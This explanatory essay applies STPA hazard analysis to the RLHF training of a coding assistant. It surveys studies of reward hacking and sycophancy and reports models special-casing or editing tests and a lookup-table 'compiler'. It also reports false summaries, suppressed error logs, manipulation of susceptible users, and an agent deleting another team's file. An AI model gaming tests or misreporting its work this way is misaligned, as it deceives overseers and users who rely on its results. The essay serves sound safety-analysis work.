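The reward model has to appear in two loops. In the loop that trains the assistant, it is a controller. It receives an output and issues a score, which determines the direction of an update. In the loop that the training team runs, it is a sensor, because the team plots its average score and uses the curve to judge whether training is going well. (It is also a controlled process, since raters' labels and refreshes change it. The PHASE guideline likewise found that roles in AI systems shift.)

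When the reward model supplies both the optimizer's feedback and the scores the team monitors, the same error can cause a problem and hide it. A thermometer hung next to a radiator has this effect if it supplies both the thermostat and the wall display. The thermostat switches the heating off too early, and the display reads 21 degrees while everyone in the room is cold. The people in the room can at least feel the cold, but a team that relies only on the reward model's scores has no such independent check. If the reward model overrates confident summaries, the optimizer makes the assistant's summaries more confident, and the team sees the average score rise as if training were succeeding.

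An analyst who treats the reward model only as a sensor will ask whether its scores are accurate on average, and can miss that training selects for outputs that the reward model scores too high. A reward model that is accurate on most outputs can therefore still push the assistant toward the few it scores wrongly. An analyst who treats it only as a controller will list its unsafe scores correctly, but may then propose that the team catch them by watching the reward curve, which plots those same scores.

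Drawing both arrows and marking that they come from the same box fixes the diagram. Feedback meant to catch the reward model's errors has to come from somewhere else, such as transcripts or evaluations with a different grader.

### Four conditions for control

A diagram can show that a controller exists without showing whether it can control the process. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal (the goal condition), be able to affect the process (action), have or be a model of the process (model), and be able to determine the state of the process (observability). Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) use a nearly identical list for safety management, with "preference function" in place of goal and "controllability" in place of action.

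In STAMP, the goals that matter are the safety constraints, so the marks below concern SC-1 and SC-2. A controller can fail here even if it has a good goal or model of some other kind.

| Controller | Goal | Action | Model | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release authority | Holds | Holds | Partly | Partly |
| Training team | Holds | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Human raters | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
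| Reward model | Fails | Holds | Partly | Partly |
| Unit tests | Fails | Holds | Fails | Partly |
| Optimizer | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The three programs do not meet the goal condition because none of them contains the constraint. The reward model estimates which answer a rater would prefer, the tests compare outputs with expected values, and the optimizer raises the score minus the KL penalty. Raters may care whether the assistant cheated, but their task is to follow an instruction sheet.

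The optimizer does not need to have honest programming as its goal, provided that somebody above it has that goal, can see what is happening and can intervene. An aircraft's brake control unit also has a narrow goal that does not include a safe flight, but the system can be safe because the crew has the wider goal and supervises the unit. In this diagram, only the training team and the release authority have the goal of honest programming, and both can only partly observe what is happening.

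The training team only partly meets the action condition because it can't set a disposition directly. It can only change the tasks, graders and settings, train the model further and check the result. The optimizer acts directly on the weights, but this can fail too. Haque and colleagues found that some standard software silently marked the weights it was supposed to train as untrainable. The model produced outputs and the software calculated updates, but the model didn't change. In STPA terms, the optimizer issued CA-4 and nothing carried it out. Some researchers may have blamed the algorithm for a software fault like this, since Haque and colleagues also note that researchers commonly regard this kind of reinforcement learning as unstable for small models and switch to other methods without looking for the cause.

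That would be a flaw in the developers' process model, which has to include the development process as well as the product. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar satellite, which began with a typing error in a data tape for the launcher's flight software. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the real tape, but none was. The coding assistant's company could easily make the same mistake. The raters could spend their time on the summaries because they assume the unit tests catch wrong code, while the engineers who write the tests assume the raters read the code.

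Observability fails completely only for the optimizer. It receives an output's tokens, but the score is its only information about whether the output was good. The graders see more, though not everything the assistant did. The training team could in principle see every session, but a disposition shows only in the right conditions. From a thousand transcripts in which the tests agree with the request, the team can't tell what the assistant would do if they disagreed.

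### Whether an optimizer has a process model

The optimizer's mark under "model" needs justifying, because it is not obvious that it makes sense to ask whether an optimizer has a model. An optimizer has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, since it is a few lines of arithmetic that the computer repeats for every weight.

STPA requires little of a process model, however. Leveson's simplest example is a thermostat's, which may contain just the current temperature, the desired temperature and a few rules about how temperature changes. In general, a process model has to include the current state, the ways it can change and the required relationship among the variables. By this standard, the optimizer's process model is unusually good, and more precise than any pilot's model of an aircraft. The optimizer has access to the exact value of every weight and can calculate how a small change to any of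 them would alter the probability of a given output. Many optimizers also store running averages of recent updates.

But this model covers only weights and scores. The optimizer has no variable for whether the assistant passed a test by acceptable means, or for what the assistant would do in a repository unlike those in the current batch. SC-1 and SC-2 concern these two matters, so the table entry is "fails".

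Conant and Ashby's theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" may not contradict this. They call a regulator good if its responses keep the outcome in a desired set whatever disturbance occurs, as when a hunter hits the bird however it flies. If the theorem applied, an optimizer that reliably raised scores would have to be a model of the assistant. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) doubt that the original result extends much beyond its restricted setting, since artificial life research has produced many systems that do a task with no apparent model. They prove a different version, in which an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. These beliefs come from the observer's interpretation and may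 be trivial.

An analyst can attribute a process model to the optimizer, but this is useful only if it helps to find causes, and its use for that is limited. When a pilot acts on a false belief, better information may correct the belief. Information that a passing solution was a cheat can affect the optimizer only if somebody changes the score. An analyst who writes "the optimizer wrongly believed that the code was good" has described the update in psychological terms without identifying anything to repair. It is more useful to write that the design gave the optimizer no input that distinguishes good code from code that passes, because this points to the graders and the people who chose them.

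### Why reward is not the model's set-point

A set-point is the value a controller is designed to maintain, such as 21 degrees on a thermostat. Reward is easily mistaken for the set-point of the training loop or for a goal that training places inside the model.

A thermostat is only a loose analogy for the training loop. A thermostat stops heating at 21 degrees, whereas the optimizer has no target score and keeps adjusting the model to raise its score. The KL penalty, however, can have a real set-point. Haque and colleagues set a target of 6 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information) for the average distance between the trained model and the reference model. Their software raises β, and with it the penalty, when the model has moved too far, and lowers it when the model has hardly moved. Like a thermostat, this loop has a target, a measurement and a correction. It limits how much the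 model changes but doesn't measure whether the change is good.

The idea that reward becomes the model's own goal is more important, because if it were true, the analyst could use it to predict what the released assistant will try to do. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of the systems that reinforcement learning produces. He argued that reward instead strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that were active, such as recognizing rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened rubbish-collecting and not button-pressing.

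One reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a system is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, which is the only red thing around, training selects equally for reaching the object, reaching red things and getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people care about other things.

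Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use on language models. A program that predicts the reward of each possible action and takes the highest does have reward as its target. He has since conceded that language models differ from the robot in that their pretraining includes text about rewards. Thoughts about getting reward may therefore already occur when reinforcement learning starts, and updates can strengthen them. According to a question on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, however, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The person asking wanted proofs or experiments that would settle how wide that range is.

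Reward hacking doesn't show whether a model aims at reward. An assistant that writes code for only the five tested inputs has found an unintended way to do the task, and it would probably do this even if it had no interest in the score. Turner treats reward hacking and aiming at reward as separate phenomena. An assistant that aimed at reward would choose a higher reward with no code written over working code with no reward, but tests of that choice are rare. In one Anthropic experiment, a model was led step by step toward rewriting its own reward function but very rarely did so, which is some evidence for Turner's view.

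For the control structure, how training changes the model matters more than who is right about future systems. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target immediately, but changing the reward function has no effect on the model until the optimizer applies more updates. After release there is normally no reward, only weights with whatever dispositions the updates produced. The analyst therefore shouldn't write "maximize reward" or "do what the customer asked" in the model's box. Both are hypotheses about what the updates produced, and the analyst can use the feedback going up the control structure to distinguish between them.

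### AI models as controllers

In the diagram so far, people fill the top two levels and the raters' box, but AI models can now do much of this work. In many training runs, a language model compares or scores outputs in place of human raters, using written instructions from the developers. The arrows for CA-2 and CA-3 still come from the same box, but the box now contains a model with its own training history. An AI grader may have learned to prefer code that passes tests, for the same reasons the assistant did. If the company uses last year's assistant to grade this year's, the two may share a disposition, so their agreement is weak evidence that the disposition is acceptable.

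A larger change occurs when AI models do the work of the training team. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports rapid progress on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models must reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Success rates were about 20 percent in 2024, and fifteen months later the benchmark was too easy to be informative. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from close to zero at the start of the year (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*). Claude also collaborated with employees on about 90 percent of their work, and in August more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company simultaneously.

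Anthropic uses the word "leads", but it hasn't handed over authority, and humans still supervise the work. An agent that chooses the next experiment, sets the learning rate and restarts a failed run is nevertheless issuing CA-5 and CA-7, so it belongs in the diagram as a controller between the training team and the optimizer. The team now controls the agent and needs feedback about both the agent and the model it is training.

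With 30,000 agents at work, people can read only a small fraction of the transcripts, so other models have to read and summarize them. The 26 percent estimate also rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so those models act as a sensor in the control loop, measuring how much the company relies on them. Anthropic also reported that safety monitoring took between 6 and 12 percent of its computing power, depending on the type of research. This figure measures effort, and a company could double it without detecting any more problems. Similarly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) argues that capability benchmarks don't show whether human oversight can keep pace with automated research, and it proposes metrics that would track this directly.

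In the coding assistant example, automation adds a loop to the diagram that the vertical layout can't show properly. The company's engineers use the released assistant to work on its successor's training software, so the assistant is at the bottom of one training run and near the top of the next. If the analyst draws a single box for "the assistant", it will appear to control itself, and it will be unclear which arrows show authority. Drawing a separate box for each version fixes this. Version 1 then appears as a controller that edits the unit tests for version 2 (CA-1), and the analyst can ask the same questions about it as about the human engineers: what goal it has, what it can observe, and who would notice if it loosened a test.

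## Listing the unsafe control actions in training

The third step, after drawing the control structure, is to list the unsafe control actions (UCAs). Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that will lead to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". For the coding assistant, the hazards are H-1 (reward hacking) and H-2 (goal misgeneralization).

### What an entry has to contain

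A complete entry has five parts. In "the autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff", the source is the autobrake, the type is "gives", the control action is the brake command and the context is a normal takeoff. Analysts put the fifth part, a link to the hazard, in brackets at the end. The type has to be one of the four ways a control action can be unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas divide the type "given when it causes a hazard" into two cases: the action is never safe in that context, or the action is right but its size or direction is wrong, as when the autobrake brakes too weakly or harder on one side. The second case matters for training because many control actions in training include a number, such as a score or a learning rate.

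A common mistake is to write the outcome instead of the context. For example, you can't turn "the autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision" into a rule about when not to brake.

Rismani and colleagues found that this step needed little modification for AI systems, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on social and organisational circumstances than on exact timing. They sorted the unsafe control actions they found into malfunctions (such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin), poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination between teams. Malfunctions were the most common in their cases. All the entries below can occur without any equipment or software breaking.

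### Ten cells out of 32

The table has 32 cells, one for each combination of the eight control actions and four types of unsafe control action. Ten are filled in. "n/a" marks a type that cannot apply, and a dash marks a cell that a full analysis would still have to cover.

| Control action | Missing | Given when it causes a hazard | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
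|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-1 Set the grading rules | – | **UCA-1:** The training team rewards passing tests when the assistant can edit the tests [H-1] | – | – |
| CA-2 Label outputs | – | **UCA-2:** Raters prefer an output whose summary claims work that the assistant did not do [H-1] | – | n/a |
| CA-3 Score an output | – | **UCA-3:** The unit tests give a full score to code that works only on the tests' inputs [H-1] | – | n/a |
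| CA-4 Apply gradient updates | – | – | – | **UCA-4:** The optimizer keeps applying updates after higher scores have stopped meaning better work [H-1]. **UCA-5:** The optimizer stops applying corrective updates while the assistant still cheats [H-1] |
| CA-5 Set the learning rate and KL penalty | – | **UCA-6:** The training team sets a weak KL penalty when raters have compared only outputs close to the reference model's [H-1] | – | – |
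| CA-6 Refresh the reward model | **UCA-7:** The training team does not refresh the reward model when the assistant's outputs no longer resemble those the raters compared [H-1] | – | – | n/a |
| CA-7 Halt or roll back the run | **UCA-8:** The training team does not halt or roll back the run after hacking has appeared [H-1] | **UCA-9:** The training team rolls back to a checkpoint saved after the hacking began [H-1] | – | n/a |
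| CA-8 Promote a checkpoint | – | **UCA-10:** The release authority promotes a checkpoint that developers have tested only under training-like conditions [H-2] | **UCA-11:** The release authority promotes a checkpoint before anyone has read its transcripts [H-1, H-2] | n/a |

Five cells are n/a because only a continuous action has a duration, and a label, a score, a refresh, a halt and a promotion are single events. A dash is not evidence of safety. For example, failing to promote a checkpoint prolongs H-1 if the assistant already in service rigs tests and the new checkpoint would fix that. This is easy to miss because a model that stays inside the company reaches no customers. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to recheck any cell they have assumed not to apply. A cell can hold several entries, as the one for gradient updates does.

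### Three entries in full

**UCA-3: The unit tests give a full score to code that works only on the tests' inputs. [H-1]** One example is the payroll function that recognizes five inputs and returns the expected overtime figures. A full score is right for most code that passes, so the entry needs a context that identifies when it is wrong. "When the tests fail to detect cheating" would be a worse context because it already partly explains the failure, and explanations belong with the loss scenarios. In the worst case, the reward model also gives the session a high score and nobody reads the transcript, so the updates make such code more likely.

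Inverting the entry produces the controller constraint that the unit tests must not give a full score to code that works only on their inputs. The tests only compare outputs with expected values, so they can't meet this constraint by themselves. The training team has to meet it by changing the tests, which is CA-1. When a controller is a program with no discretion, a constraint on it usually becomes a duty of the people one level up.

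**UCA-8: The training team does not halt or roll back the run after hacking has appeared. [H-1]** This entry belongs under "missing" because a run continues until someone stops it, and the control structure has no action for keeping it going. The context is "after hacking has appeared" rather than "after the team has noticed the hacking" so that it includes the case where nobody looked.

If the team halts the run only after the habit is well established, that is a separate entry under "too late". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyzes a similar case for a deployed agent, in which the company's oversight team stops the agent after it has produced harmful outputs. The study offers two explanations: either the team knows it should act but the decision procedure is slow, or the warning signal is delayed or lost on its way to the team.

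In Thomas's template, a timing entry becomes a requirement that the controller shall provide a command within a set time of a stated event. For training, that might be "the training team shall halt the run within N updates of the first session in which the assistant rigs a test". The company then has to choose N and decide how common test-rigging must be to count as having appeared. One such session in a million may not justify stopping an expensive run, but one in a hundred surely does.

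**UCA-10: The release authority promotes a checkpoint that developers have tested only under training-like conditions. [H-2]** If the tests agree with the request in every evaluation task, a checkpoint that would restore the old overtime rate scores the same as one that would raise the rate as the customer asked.

The safest course is to list two versions of this unsafe control action, one in which the release authority promotes a thinly tested checkpoint and one in which it promotes a checkpoint that puts passing a test ahead of the request. The second version is logically stricter, because promoting a thinly tested checkpoint leads to H-2 only if the checkpoint has the wrong disposition, which makes thin testing a cause and not the context. But the release authority can't see dispositions, so it can't follow a constraint that depends on seeing them. It can follow the constraint from the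 first version, which is not to promote a checkpoint until someone has tried it in repositories where a test contradicts the request. STPA's worst-case assumption also supports the first version, because the analyst must treat an untested disposition as present. The second version still covers a checkpoint that passes these tests and misbehaves anyway.

### One update, one phase or the whole run

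The entries for gradient updates are harder to write than those for an aircraft brake, because a single update can almost never cause an accident, while one mistimed brake command can.

Suppose that the assistant special-cases the tests in 0.1 percent of sessions at the start, and that each update multiplies the odds of its doing so by 1.001. After n updates the odds are

odds(n) = odds(0) × 1.001ⁿ

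One update raises the cheating rate from 0.1 percent to 0.1001 percent. After 5,000 updates the rate is about 13 percent, and after 10,000 it is about 96 percent. Real training is less regular, partly because updates can reinforce cheating only when it occurs in a session. Still, no single update in the series should be called the unsafe one.

An analyst who treats a single update as the control action therefore has two bad options. The analyst can list the update as safe, but then the list omits the hazard that 10,000 such updates create together. Or the analyst can give the context as "after 9,999 similar updates", which attributes the danger entirely to the context rather than the action. The single update is the right unit only for sudden faults, such as the infinite values that trigger the automatic rollback in the pipeline built by Haque and colleagues.

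Treating the whole run as one action has the opposite fault. "The optimizer applies a training run that produces a cheating model" repeats H-1 with the optimizer added as the source, and it doesn't identify a point at which anyone could intervene.

Senczyszyn and colleagues had a related problem with their delivery drone. Its policy is a neural network, in which they could not isolate the decision behind an individual control action, and analyzing every combination of state and action at once would have been intractable. They divided the mission into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and looked for unsafe actions in each. Their phases divide a flight by an already trained policy, but the idea also applies to training if a phase means a period when the tasks, graders and settings stay the same. A new phase begins when the team rewrites the raters' instructions,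 updates the reward model or changes the KL penalty, so each phase starts with a decision that someone made and could be asked to change.

At this scale CA-4 is a continuous action, like holding down a brake pedal, so the fourth column applies, and "applied too long" means over-optimization (UCA-4). Early in a phase, higher scores mostly come from better code. Later these improvements run out, and much of the remaining gain in score comes from exploiting errors in the graders. The optimizer does the same thing throughout, but an update that would have been useful in the first week does harm in the fifth.

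A training phase that is "stopped too soon" usually leaves the assistant worse at programming, and uselessness is not among the listed losses. Stopping early becomes hazardous when the phase is meant to correct a behavior (UCA-5). Suppose the team finds that the assistant edits tests, adds a phase to remove the habit, and ends it when 50 sampled transcripts look clean. If the assistant still edits tests in one session out of 200, there is about a 78 percent chance that a sample of 50 will show no sign of it.

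The choice between one continuous action and separate "start" and "stop" commands is mostly a matter of convenience. Leveson and Thomas show that both ways of describing the autobrake reveal the same problems, since "stopped braking too early" becomes "gave the stop command too early". In the training run, over-optimization appears under CA-4 as updates applied for too long and under CA-7 as a halt that came late or never. Both entries are worth keeping because their causes differ. The optimizer has no input from which it could determine when to stop, while the training team could find out.

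Analysis by phase can miss a large cumulative change, because each phase may change the model by an acceptable amount but in the same direction. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* describes this weakness in code review, which checks each change to a codebase but not the overall state that the changes produce. For training, the remedy is to keep the phase as the normal unit of analysis and add one comparison over the whole run, between the starting model and the final checkpoint.

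### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A list written for an invented company can be made to look complete, so it needs a test on a real case. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Most of the detail comes from the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

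The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, the use of user feedback and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched it.

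OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the new version, called HH internally. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, but going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

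The hazard is H-1, because the model earned approval in a way that OpenAI's published guidelines discourage. The decisions fit into the table as follows. The last column shows whether an analyst could have written the entry before 24 April 2025.

| Decision | Entry | Possible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the thumbs signal to the reward | CA-1, given: the team rewards users' approval when users approve of flattery | Yes |
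| Combine several changes | CA-1, given: the team combines reward changes when their joint effect on flattery is unmeasured | In general terms |
| Launch the update | CA-8, given: the release authority promotes a checkpoint that nobody has tested for flattery and that expert testers have questioned | Yes |
| Withdraw it after the weekend | No control action in the structure | Yes, by checking the constraints |
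| Restore the March version | No control action in the structure | The entry yes, the fact perhaps not |

Anyone who fills in such a table now knows what happened after the release, so showing that an analyst could have made an entry beforehand requires evidence from that time. There is plenty of such evidence for the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher warned about sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Five months before the update, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated feedback of this type, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

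That result is also a reason to doubt the A/B tests, because harm confined to 2 percent of users barely changes an average. A control diagram would have shown another reason. The tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same thing as the reward. A model trained to collect thumbs-up would be expected to do well on them.

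The launch decision is close to UCA-10, except that it involves flattery instead of conflicting tests. The sources disagree about what the testers said. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters when identifying causes, because a warning that was never clearly given needs a different fix from one that managers overruled. It doesn't change the UCA, because the UCA's context is the state of the checkpoint and its testing, not what anyone believed about them.

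In the control structure drawn for the coding assistant, the release authority can promote a checkpoint (CA-8) and the training team can roll back a run (CA-7), but nobody can withdraw a released model. An analyst could have found this gap without an accident, because SC-4 requires the developers to "correct or withdraw" a model that pursues an unintended goal. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* found a similar imbalance in AI developers' published frameworks, which name a controller that may expand a deployment but none that may contract it. To fix the gap, the analyst returns to step 2 and adds a ninth control action, **CA-9: withdraw a released checkpoint**, issued by the release authority. OpenAI's withdrawal then goes under "too late", and the restoration of GG goes under "given", because it replaced one sycophantic model with a milder one. UCA-9 is the same mistake inside a training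 run. The overnight change to the system prompt also needs an arrow in the control structure, because it altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

The particulars in the entry come from hindsight, because nobody could have predicted from a table before the release that these changes together would outweigh the primary reward signal. Even afterwards, OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later proved that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the model's high-reward answers before training. An analyst could now replace the context "when users approve of flattery" with this more exact condition, which a team could check for before a run.

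The thumbs signal is also easy to rank first only in hindsight. An analyst in early 2025 would have had it on a list with dozens of other entries, and STPA's third step gives no reason to put it at the top. Nor would the entry have stopped the launch by itself, since OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and knew of its testers' reservations. OpenAI lacked a rule for how those reservations should affect a release. It adopted one afterwards, committing to block launches over behaviour problems on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good. This rule restates the launch entry as a constraint, and it could have been written from that entry a year earlier.

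## Inadequate feedback from graders as a cause of reward hacking

In STPA's fourth step, analysts explain why an unsafe control action would occur. For the entries linked to H-1 (reward hacking), "inadequate feedback" is too broad an explanation because it covers at least four different faults, which need different repairs.

### Reward hacking in current models

Rates of reward hacking differ widely between current models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan also counts behavior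 other than cheating on tests, such as when an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that on an unfinished benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Peralice calls these results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

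*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks for coding agents, ranging from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check features one at a time. It never sees the held-out tests, which check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification requires everything that either set checks.

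Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between an agent's two pass rates the reward hacking gap. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. On the largest tasks it reached 100 points in the worst case, meaning the code passed every visible test and no held-out test. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the visible tests' inputs and the right answers. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code did not reliably shrink the gap.

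The gap probably overstates reward hacking, however, since a genuine attempt can pass the visible tests and still fail the hidden ones because of a bug. For this reason, *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts only confirmed cheats, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, and some of that may be due to lack of skill, though this is a less likely explanation for the table of stored answers.

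Impossible problems avoid this ambiguity because no honest solution can pass. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on such problems as 37.5 percent, or 20 percent when the prompt discouraged hacking. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 are 45 and 37.5 percent.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects after removing every copy of the answer from the environment. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to the models learning the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui inferred it from the finished models' behaviour and did not observe their training.

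None of those searches could have succeeded, so *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, distinguishes hacks that are present from hacks that are effective. For example, if the agent weakens a hidden test, the hack is present but ineffective, because the grading software discards the edit and restores the test. An ineffective attempt doesn't meet H-1, which requires a high score. Such attempts still matter, because the disposition behind them would produce H-1 wherever a company had secured its graders less carefully.

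### Four loss scenarios

The *STPA Handbook* warns against listing single factors, such as "sensor failure", instead of writing scenarios, because a list doesn't show how the factors combine. A scenario also has to explain why the feedback was inadequate. The four scenarios below do this for the coding assistant.

| | Loss scenario | STPA causal factor |
|---|---|---|
| LS-1 | Raters prefer a session whose summary falsely claims that the assistant ran the tests [UCA-2]. Their screen shows the summary and the edited files but not the commands. | The necessary feedback does not exist |
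| LS-2 | Raters prefer such a session [UCA-2] even though the screen shows the commands. They have two minutes and misread a long log. | The controller receives correct feedback but misinterprets it |
| LS-3 | The unit tests give a full score to code that recognizes their five inputs [UCA-3]. The rule awards full marks for five correct outputs, however the code produces them. | The specified control algorithm is flawed |
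| LS-4 | The training team does not halt the run after hacking has appeared [UCA-8]. It watches only the average reward, which rises as the hacking spreads. | The sensor reports correct but misleading information |

The handbook's example of the causal factor in LS-4 is a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero because the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still sliding. The reading is accurate, but it doesn't mean the aircraft has stopped. The average reward can mislead the training team in the same way, as the A/B tests of GPT-4o misled OpenAI.

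The faults also occur in different parts of the loop. The diagram in Thomas (2017), *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, puts missing feedback and inaccurate measurements on the path up to the controller, and flawed decision-making and incorrect process models inside the controller. By this division, LS-1 and LS-4 are faults in the information that reaches a controller, while LS-2 and LS-3 are faults in how a controller uses information it already has.

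A causal factor explains little without a scenario. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* attaches the same label, "Inadequate operation; flawed process model", to an agent that developers trained to value privacy highly and to one that has developed a separate goal of increasing its own learning. Developers would need to respond to these two agents quite differently, and the label doesn't indicate how.

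### Raters who see only part of the work

In LS-1, careful raters can still teach the assistant to mislead them. To see how, it helps to know how their choices become scores. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater's choice between two answers depends on the difference between their scores:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Here x is the request, and r is the score the reward model learns. If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. If one answer scores one unit higher, raters choose it about 73 percent of the time. Developers train the reward model by adjusting r to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

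The formula contains no term for what the raters could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when raters see only part of a session and have to guess the rest. In the paper, G is the true value of a session and G_obs is the value raters would expect it to have, given what they see. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, so training favours sessions that look good.

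One of their examples is close to the coding assistant's work. An agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent has suppressed error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, the agent learns to suppress the errors.

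Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for when an agent, compared with the best possible policy, makes raters overestimate its work by more on average and makes its work look better to them. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent gets raters to underestimate its work by less but does worse work as a result. For example, it may prove that an installation succeeded by producing a long log that nobody wants to read.

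Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur if what a rater sees depends only on what happened and the policy that looks best is not truly the best. The comparison must be with a truly best policy that does not look best. The theorem assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula given their beliefs, which the researchers consider optimistic, so the result doesn't rely on raters being careless.

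Better statistics can only partly make up for the missing information. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method a correct description of what raters believed about the parts they couldn't see. It then found the best policy in three, while the ordinary method found it in none. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' choices can't establish a separate value for each case, however many of these logs they compare. Addressing LS-1 therefore requires a new kind of information, such as the list of commands.

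### Raters who see the work and misjudge it

Raters who are shown everything can still misjudge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared people's judgments of two models' answers before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem, and they could write their own tests and run the code.

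After training, people approved of the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The share of wrong answers accepted on the reading questions rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so inattention doesn't explain the change in programming.

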